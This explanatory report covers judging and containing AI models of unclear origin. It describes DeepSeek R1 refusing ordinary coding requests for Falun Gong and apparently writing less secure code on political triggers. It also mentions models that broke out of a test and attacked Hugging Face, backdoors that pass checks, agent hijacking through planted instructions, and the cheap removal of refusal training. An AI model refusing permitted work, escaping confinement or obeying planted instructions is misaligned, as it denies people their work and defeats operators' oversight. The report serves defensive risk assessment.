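| No addition | 19% | CrowdStrike's November study |
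| Industrial control system | 22.8% | The earlier press account |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | CrowdStrike's November study |
| Industrial control system for Islamic State | 42.1% | The earlier press account |

If the two sets of figures are comparable, almost half of the increase came from mentioning an industrial control system. Mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points, or 11 answers in 250, which could easily be due to chance. The figure for Islamic State is too large to attribute to chance, even though it may be based on only about 100 answers because R1 refused 61 percent of requests for that group.

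The automatic judge could also have affected the comparison. If its mistakes were random, they would make a real difference look smaller. But if it was more likely to flag code that mentioned a banned group, it could show a difference where none existed. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that wording strongly affects such judges. In one of its tests, Meta's Llama 4 flagged 91 percent of the vulnerable C and C++ samples after a neutral prompt and 54 percent after a positively worded one. CrowdStrike does not say whether its judge could see the group's name, which R1 might well have included in the code.

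### R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong

R1 refused 45 percent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while the Western models in the study almost always wrote it. This result is much stronger than the one about vulnerabilities, because the difference is very large and measuring it doesn't require judging how secure the code is.

CrowdStrike could also read the reasoning that R1 writes before it answers. R1 sometimes noted that Falun Gong was a sensitive group, made a detailed plan for the task, often with pieces of code, and then replied with one sentence saying that it couldn't help. Since no outside filter was running, the refusal must have come from the weights. R1 learned this refusal in training, and nobody can operate it from outside, although CrowdStrike's name for it, an "intrinsic kill switch", suggests otherwise. For most companies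 it would be a nuisance rather than a security problem, because the customer sees at once that there is no code.

### Sabotage, censorship training or emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code. VentureBeat, however, wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" China's rules, which implies intent.

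The details of the study also fit poorly with sabotage. A developer that wanted to harm Falun Gong's software would not have its model refuse nearly half of the requests, since each refusal encourages the user to go elsewhere. It would also want the harmful code to run and look sound, but the code for the Tibetan payment system was not valid PHP. The largest reported effect concerned Islamic State, which is not a particular enemy of the Chinese Communist Party. A clumsy saboteur could have produced these results, but they can be explained without one. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Washington Post that people had worried about this kind of sabotage "largely without evidence".

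A side effect of censorship training is a more plausible explanation. China's censorship rules required DeepSeek to train R1 to avoid certain subjects. Training that makes a model refuse some requests about Falun Gong could also make it do worse on those it accepts. R1's reasoning treated the group's name as sensitive even when the task was only to write code.

CrowdStrike itself suggests a broader version of this idea, that political training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that these words then made it behave badly in general. This would resemble what Betley and colleagues in 2025 called "emergent misalignment", the spread from one narrow bad habit to general misbehaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes, and the resulting model also gave malicious answers to many questions unrelated to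 programming. The same code did not have this effect when the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a security class.

The comparison is loose because Betley and colleagues trained models on bad code and got bad behaviour on other subjects, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to cause bad code, and only when certain words appear. No one has shown that political training has this effect in R1. The large effect for Islamic State fits a negative association fairly well, but R1 could have learned such an association from ordinary news articles as easily as from political training.

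The difference may instead come from the training data, which probably contained far more good professional code connected with the United States than with Tibet. In the earlier tests, R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients. CrowdStrike could have checked this explanation by including places that are remote but not politically sensitive in China, such as Botswana or Uruguay, but it included none. It could also have tested one of the versions of R1 from which others had removed the censorship. If that version wrote equally secure code for all clients, censorship training would be the likely cause.

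### Attempts to replicate the result

CrowdStrike's result does not seem to have been independently replicated. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes a failed public attempt by gersonkroiz (a username) and a colleague. They compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a neutral prompt on 20 tasks, with five answers to each, and saw no noticeable difference in how vulnerable the code was. The result was the same when they asked the language model judging the code simpler yes-or-no questions, and when they used a public set of 282 security tests that checks code with a fixed-rule program instead. R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally when the prompt mentioned the triggers.

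This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it looks. If the true rates were 19 and 27.2 percent, comparing two sets of 100 answers would show a statistically significant difference only about 28 percent of the time, and comparing two sets of 282 would show one about 64 percent of the time. The two researchers also acknowledge that they had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out details they needed. In one of their tests, the judge rated 85 percent of R1's code as vulnerable even with no trigger, which left little room for an increase. A reader who looked through the answers thought the judge was largely right, and R1's customers might find so much vulnerable code more worrying than any effect of the word "Tibet".

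There is also little evidence about other models. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the Western models did not show the effect in the same way, but CrowdStrike published only their baselines, not their results with the triggers. CrowdStrike makes one specific comparison, with a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This model often showed even stronger effects than R1. CrowdStrike points out that other models may well have triggers of their own, and *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that very small changes to a prompt can cause security holes in code even when the prompt has no political subject.

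### Which weaknesses depend on a model's origin

A model's resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking depends mostly on how much work the developer put into safety training and on whether anyone runs filters around the model, rather than on its country of origin. Llama 3.1, an American model, did almost as badly as DeepSeek's R1 in Cisco's test, and GLM-5.2 did better than the other Chinese models in CAISI's. DeepSeek released V4 Pro with a weakness that had already been publicly reported in V3.2, which suggests that fixing it was not a priority.

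A model's country of origin is a rough guide to how much protection it will need. In these tests, the American closed models resisted attacks better than the Chinese open-weight ones, so a buyer with no other information should expect a new Chinese release to need more protection. Once someone has tested the particular version, knowing where it was developed adds very little.

Political slant depends more directly on where a model was made, because Chinese law requires it and American law does not. But training data can spread the slant to models made elsewhere, as Nemotron's answers about Taiwan suggest. American developers can also impose their own opinions. Uren cites answers from Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, that described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

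If R1 really does write less secure code on political subjects, its Chinese origin is probably part of the reason, since the most likely causes include censorship training. Avoiding Chinese base models would not be enough to avoid this, because the smaller model with the stronger effects was built from Meta's Llama. A startup that checked only the base model would have recorded it as American.

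## How a company can judge and contain a model of unclear origin

People who fear Chinese weights disagree with people who treat weights as an ordinary software component about how much a model's maker matters. A third group avoids much of this dispute by distrusting every model, regardless of who made it, and limiting the harm it can do.

When the House committees warned that ordinary evaluations may miss risks in Chinese models, Uren replied that companies should assume the same of any AI system they deploy. The models that broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face were American and closed, which gives his view some support.

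DoorDash told the committees that it applies this principle by treating "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted", checking model files with cryptographic hashes, accepting only secure file formats and using several overlapping guardrails. Web developers have long handled text from visitors in much the same way. If a model proposes a refund, for example, an ordinary program checks the amount and the customer's order before paying, as it would for a request from a web form. DoorDash gave this account to lawmakers investigating the company, so it is evidence of the company's policy, not of how well the policy works.

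Under DoorDash's rule, a model gets no more freedom after its hash is verified. By contrast, someone who treats the model as an "ordinary component" may let it run freely once its source and hash are confirmed.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to government policy. It proposes testing all AI models for safety before and after release, and letting authorities make market access depend on the results. Assaf Morag, a researcher at the security company Flare, says in ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* that a company should examine an AI model as carefully as any cloud provider, whether the model comes from China, the United States or Europe.

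A company that distrusts every model at the start can still treat them differently later. If one model follows hidden instructions ten times as often as another, the company has good reason to give the first one fewer tools. A model's origin also still matters for law and supply, whatever technical safeguards the company uses.

### What small firms can manage and what checks miss

Most startups, unlike DoorDash, have no security department. Oliver Simonnet of the security company CultureAI told ITPro that self-hosting "adds an extra layer of security challenges". Morag said that closed models generally come with stronger vendor support and managed security controls.

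The savings from an open-weight model grow with use, but much of the work of securing it costs a small firm as much as a large one. Sai Molige of the security company Forescout says Chinese models cost 60 to 90 percent less to run than the alternatives. At that rate, a startup that spends $60,000 a year on a closed model would save $36,000 to $54,000 by switching, but most of that would be gone if self-hosting took up a quarter of an engineer's time.

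However, the startup would need many of the same safeguards with a closed model, which weakens the objection. In the hijacking competition that CAISI helped analyse, attackers succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. A small firm can also reduce the work by limiting what the system can do and see. An assistant that has no tools and sees one customer's data at a time needs far less protection than an agent that can read every mailbox.

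A company could follow a careful procedure exactly and still install a model with a well-made backdoor, because some hidden failures could pass every check. Containment deals with part of this problem. For example, a firewall that blocks connections to unknown addresses will stop the model from sending data to them, even if nobody knows what caused the attempt.

But a firewall doesn't stop a company from using a harmful answer. If a coding model leaves a subtle security hole in a login page, a programmer who misses it will copy it into the product. Distrusting every model is therefore a good defence against harmful actions but a weaker one against harmful content. A company should work out which is the greater risk for its product.

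### Listing the models in use

A company first needs a list of the models it uses, because it cannot test or replace a model it doesn't know it has. It can then choose who runs each model, check its files, test it on the company's own tasks, limit what it can access, review its output and plan for its replacement.

Invoices are a poor source for a list of the models a company uses, since neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Engineers have to search the company's code for model names, its storage for weights files and its network records for calls to outside AI services. Under30CEO's *Chinese AI Models Face a Rethink as Cursor Weighs an Exit* (2026) advises founders to include fine-tuned versions and any models that vendors run for them, and to trace each model to the base model it was built from.

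Models inside vendors' products are the hardest to find. Anysphere did not mention Kimi K2.5 when it released Composer 2, so users could not have listed it among the models they relied on. A company can ask each vendor to name the base model, the version and the host, and to give notice before any of them changes. The vendor may not know the full answer, but if it gives a false answer in a contract, the customer has a claim against it. A company that holds a model's weights can also compare them with those of a model they may derive from.

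A list of the models a company runs mainly helps it respond faster when someone discovers a problem, and does not improve the models' behaviour. If researchers publish a flaw in one version of Qwen, a company with an accurate list can find out within the hour whether it runs that version, including in software it bought.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials puts such a list in a standard form that a supplier can pass to its customers. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) propose one under the heading "Know What Is Running". The technology analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted on longform.social, says it must record a model's base, the history of its derivatives, the datasets used and the country where the model is hosted, and that companies must keep it up to date.

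The table shows a possible entry for an invented tool that summarises support calls.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Support summariser, version 3 |
| File | Safetensors format, with its SHA-256 hash |
| Base model | A Qwen model, with its exact version and hash |
| Later changes | Fine-tuned by the company, then compressed to 8 bits per weight |
| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 past summaries, written by the company's own staff |
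| Original training data | Not published by the developer |
| Licence | Name and version, with any limits on commercial use |
| Host | Rented servers in Virginia |
| Surrounding software | Serving program and code libraries, with their versions |
| Tests | Dates, results and the version tested |

For most open-weight models, the only accurate entry for the original training data is "not published". Writing this is better than leaving the entry blank, because a blank could also mean that nobody asked.

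Two standard formats let programs read such lists. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5, released in 2023. A CycloneDX file can include a model card, which gives the model's task, datasets and known limitations, and a pedigree, which lists the models it was derived from. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. It can link a model to its training data and to the model it descends from.

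Either format can contain false statements. A vendor that had fine-tuned Kimi could write that it trained its model from scratch, and a program checking the file would find no error. A digital signature would prove who made the claim, which helps in a dispute, but not whether the claim is true.

US agencies have published guidance on parts of the problem. In May 2025, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and several allied agencies advised organisations to record where their AI data comes from and to protect it with hashes and digital signatures. A company can do this for its own fine-tuning data, but it cannot recover the missing history of someone else's model. NIST's March 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning covers poisoning, backdoors and hidden instructions. NIST says that existing defences against hidden instructions are incomplete and suggests designing applications on the assumption that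 such attacks are possible, which is close to DoorDash's rule.

NIST followed in December 2025 with a preliminary draft that adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on how to secure agents, which suggests that official advice on these products, the riskiest ones, was still at an early stage. The September 2026 advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI is mainly for American developers whose models others copy, not for companies that adopt the copies.

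### Choosing a host and checking the files

Once the list is complete, the company decides who should run each model. Morag told ITPro he would ask where the model runs, what data leaves the company, who operates the servers, how updates arrive and whether anyone can audit the model independently. A company should also ask a host how long it keeps prompts and whether it compresses the model, because compression can change the model's answers.

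The choice of host mostly determines who can read the data, but it does not change what the model learned in training. A startup without operations staff is often safer using an established cloud provider than running its own server, because a badly configured server can expose the conversations that self-hosting was meant to protect.

Hashes, safe file formats and fixed versions protect the company against a file that someone has replaced or filled with malicious code. It makes sense to load a new model for the first time on a machine that stores no passwords and has no internet connection, in case a check has missed something. A developer's own backdoor would pass all of these checks.

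### Testing on the company's own tasks

Public benchmarks seldom resemble a company's work, so larger adopters write their own, such as DoorDash's DashBench. In July 2026 DoorDash said that its AI code reviewer gave simpler tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to Anthropic's Fable 5. On DashBench this pair did better than the combination of Anthropic models DoorDash was then using, and cost less, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection into a Governance Test*. This is good evidence about quality and price, but a quality benchmark would probably not detect a model that behaves badly only in rare conditions.

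Testers can look for some of those conditions with paired prompts, which take fairly little work. The tester writes two versions of a request that differ in one detail that should not affect the answer, then compares the results. A company that sells a coding tool might ask for the same payment page twice, once for a bank in Taiwan and once for a bank in Uruguay. An insurer might change only the claimant's name, or translate the claim into each language its customers use. Whoever scores the answers should not know which version produced them.

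Only pairs in which exactly one version fails help show whether the country makes a difference. Suppose a company tests 200 pairs. In 15 of them only the Taiwanese version has a security hole, and in five only the Uruguayan version does. If the country made no difference, each of these 20 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to five would happen about 4 percent of the time. This result justifies a closer look but doesn't prove there is a problem. A company that tries ten different details has about a one in three chance of seeing such a split for at least one of them by luck alone (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34), so it should repeat any surprising result on new tasks.

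If the product is an agent, the tests should also cover hijacking. An engineer can put instructions in emails, documents and web pages that the agent reads, and count how often it follows them. Testing the finished agent is better than testing the base model, because some backdoors appear only after fine-tuning.

A derivative also needs its own refusal test, because it may refuse far less often than the original model. The committees' report says that someone cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny.

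Tests like these find common weaknesses and the few that appear only under conditions someone thought to test, but they don't find a trigger that only an attacker knows.

### Limiting data, credentials and actions

Because tests miss things, a company also needs limits that hold when the model misbehaves, and ordinary software outside the model must enforce them. A system prompt that tells an agent never to delete records is just more text to the model, and a hijacked agent may ignore it. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete, the agent can't delete records even when it is hijacked.

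The company can limit the data it exposes by removing card numbers before text reaches the model and fetching only the record of the customer who is asking. It can keep passwords and keys in a separate program that carries out a few approved operations for the agent, so the agent never receives them and cannot leak them. It can also limit the agent's actions by allowing connections only to named addresses and asking a person to approve anything hard to undo, such as a payment or a change to the live product.

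These limits also protect against ordinary mistakes, which are probably much more common than sabotage. They don't prevent harm done through permitted actions. An agent that may refund up to $50 without approval could give away $500,000 in 10,000 refunds unless the company also caps the daily total. Human approval also becomes less reliable as requests increase, since someone who has to approve 200 a day will soon stop reading them.

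Restricting a model also makes it less useful. Forgepoint Capital's *Open Source AI Is Back and Nobody’s Hands Are Clean*, an essay from a venture capital firm, points out that people want tools for their ability to act on the world, which also makes an untrusted tool risky. A company can isolate a simple model almost completely, but not an agent that has to book travel, answer email and update the accounts.

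### Reviewing code and keeping logs

When the danger lies in a model's output, the company has to check that output. Molige told ITPro that companies should scan all generated code meant for production, whichever model wrote it. CrowdStrike's study supports this advice. On ordinary requests, the Chinese model R1 wrote vulnerable code only slightly more often than a Western open model did, so a company that reviewed only R1's code would miss nearly as many vulnerabilities in the Western model's code.

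Fixed-rule scanners are good at finding familiar mistakes, such as a password written directly into the code, but worse at finding pages that check who the user is without checking what that user may see. Someone who knows the product should therefore read any change to logins, payments or encryption.

Many companies add a second model as a reviewer, which works best when the two models come from different base models. Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of security holes. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one hole in 1,000 (0.1³). If they all miss the same kind of hole, they may together miss as many as one in ten. A writer and a reviewer fine-tuned from the same base could easily share a blind spot or a backdoor. DoorDash's use of Kimi K2.6 as a code reviewer carries a related risk, because if the model fails, it will probably do so by not reporting a flaw. A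 company can safely add such a model's warnings to those from other checks, but it should not use the model's approval to dismiss the other warnings.

A company that keeps logs of its prompts, outputs, tool calls and model versions can search them if somebody later publishes a trigger, and find the affected code or messages. Without logs, it would have to review everything the model wrote. But a full log also contains customers' conversations, as did the database that DeepSeek left open to the internet. The company has to protect the log and decide how long to keep it, because deleting records makes later searches less complete.

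### Planning a replacement

A company may have to stop using a model because of a fault, a new law or a change in the licence. In July 2026 Uren wrote that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. CEPA's *The AI Kill Switch* warns that technical evaluations leave out the risks in licence agreements. The company should therefore read the licence of each new version, even when the model is free.

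How quickly a company can replace a model depends on how it uses the model. According to IANS, DoorDash said it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, but that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. If that model had a serious flaw, DoorDash would have to work around the flaw until it replaced the model, or switch off the feature that relied on it.

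Anysphere, which is considering a move away from Chinese models, has a harder problem because it trained its own product on top of Kimi K2.5. It has not named a replacement, according to Under30CEO. It can draw on help from its owner, SpaceX, which develops the Grok models that Anysphere has helped train. But a new base would lack what Composer 2 learned from Anysphere's own training, so Anysphere would have to repeat much of that work. That training used about three-quarters of the computing behind the model, if the executive's figure is right.

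A startup can keep its costs down by sending all requests through one internal interface, so that it can change models by changing a setting. Prompts tuned to one model and any fine-tuning will not carry over, so the company should keep its fine-tuning data and tests, and occasionally run part of its traffic on the alternative model. After the Hugging Face attack, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gave similar advice to companies that use closed models, warning that they may be stuck when a closed model refuses to help if they have no tested open-weight model in reserve.

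The right replacement also depends on why the company is dropping its current model. Switching from Kimi to Qwen would not help if Congress banned Chinese models, and a model derived from Qwen might share Qwen's faults. An American open-weight model would avoid both problems unless it was itself derived from a Chinese one. But the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the independent ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models, so the company might have to accept worse results or pay for a closed model.

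### Three uses

How much of this a company needs depends on what the model does, as the two chairmen accepted in their letter to DoorDash.

A model that summarises support calls, as one of Airbnb's does, handles private data but does not need to act on it, so the choice of host matters most. A customer could still try to hijack the model, for instance by saying during the call that the summary must record an approved refund. The company should check refunds against its payment records and keep the original call, so nobody has to rely on the summary. It should also display summaries as plain text, with no images or links that could send data elsewhere.

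Reading samples will reveal common faults but not rare ones. If a company produces 250,000 summaries a day and staff check 300 of them, they will see a fault that affects 1 percent of summaries about three times a day, but a fault that affects one in 100,000 only about once a year. Many companies can accept this because one bad summary does little harm. With these limits, a cheap model of unclear origin is a reasonable choice for this work.

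A coding agent with production credentials is close to the opposite case. It reads bug reports, web pages and other people's code, any of which may contain an attacker's instructions, and it can change the live product or copy its data. No test result justifies giving such credentials to any current model without further limits. The company can have the agent work on a copy of the system with invented data and propose changes, which a separate program installs after tests and human review. If an emergency requires live access, the company can give the agent a narrow permission that expires within the hour. The code the agent writes may still be dangerous, so a startup has good reason to pay more for a model that has done well against attacks written specially for it, and to use the cheaper one for simpler jobs, as DoorDash does.

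If a startup sells to a federal contractor, the law may rule out a model before the startup tests it. The existing orders cover DeepSeek, and the wider ban that the committees propose would allow only narrow waivers. The startup therefore needs a record of everyone who trained its model, not only those who trained the base model. For example, DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama has an American base but would still be a problem under the existing orders.

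Mint reports that the proposed ban would also apply to the use of Chinese models "in the performance of federal contracts". A startup might then break the rule by writing contract code with a tool built on Kimi, even if the model is well contained and the delivered product has no AI in it. The safest course is to ask the contractor in writing what its contract forbids, and to keep both a version of the product and the tools used to build it free of Chinese models.

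### A hypothetical decision

A company that has done all this still doesn't know how likely a serious failure is, but it can calculate the probability at which the expected loss would cancel out the saving. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a cheaper model saves a company $400,000 a year, and a serious failure would cost it $20 million. Both the cheap model and the expensive one can fail, so what counts is the difference between their yearly probabilities of failure, p₁ and p₀. The cheap model is worth using, on average, if

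(p₁ − p₀) × $20,000,000 < $400,000,

which means that p₁ − p₀ has to be below 2 percent. If containment reduces the loss to $2 million whichever model the company uses, the break-even point rises to 20 percent.

Containment and replacement also cost money. Suppose the cheap model needs $150,000 of extra work a year, and there is a 20 percent chance each year that the company will have to replace it, which would take three engineers six months. At $250,000 a year per engineer, the replacement would cost $375,000, or $75,000 a year on average.

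| Assumptions | Net yearly saving | Loss in a serious failure | Break-even added probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | $400,000 | $20 million | 2% |
| Containment at no extra cost | $400,000 | $2 million | 20% |
| Containment costs $150,000 a year | $250,000 | $2 million | 12.5% |
| Possible replacement included | $175,000 | $2 million | 8.75% |

The company can now ask its engineers whether the added risk is above or below a given figure, which is much easier to answer than how large the risk is. An added risk of 2 percent a year means one extra serious failure every 50 years on average. If the engineers' guesses range from 0.1 to 1 percent, they would all accept the cheap model even though their guesses differ by a factor of ten. If the guesses range from 0.5 to 5 percent, the engineers cannot agree on whether to accept the model without containment, but with containment even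 the highest guess is below the break-even point. Reducing the possible loss may therefore be a better use of money than another month of tests.

It can mislead, though, when failures are frequent. Suppose the two email agents described earlier, one hijacked in 48 percent of attempts and the other in 4 percent, each face 50 attempts in a year. The first is almost certain to fail at least once, and the second has an 87 percent chance of doing so. The difference of 13 points is below 20 percent, which seems to favour the first agent, but that agent would fail about 24 times and the second about twice. At $2 million per failure, the 22 extra failures would cost $44 million. For a product under regular attack, the company should compare the expected number of failures.

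Expected loss also doesn't show whether failures are likely to happen together. Suppose a company has ten products, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of a $2 million loss. The expected loss is $400,000 a year whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the company will practically never lose $20 million in one year. If all ten products use the same model and the same trigger affects them all, the chance of losing $20 million in a year is 2 percent, and many companies would not survive that loss. Using one model throughout the business saves work but makes this outcome more likely.

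Containment may fail when the model does, perhaps because an attacker has found a way around both. If this happens in one in ten serious failures, the average loss rises from $2 million to $3.8 million, and the break-even point in the table's second row falls from 20 to about 10.5 percent.

The calculation also counts only the company's losses. Suppose an uncontained failure costs the company $20 million and its customers another $30 million in unrecovered losses. Counting both lowers the break-even point from 2 percent to 0.8 percent. For the owners of a startup with only $3 million to lose, the cheap model without containment makes financial sense up to an added failure probability of about 13 percent, because customers and creditors would bear the rest of the losses. A customer of such a startup should redo the calculation with its own losses before accepting the startup's choice of model.
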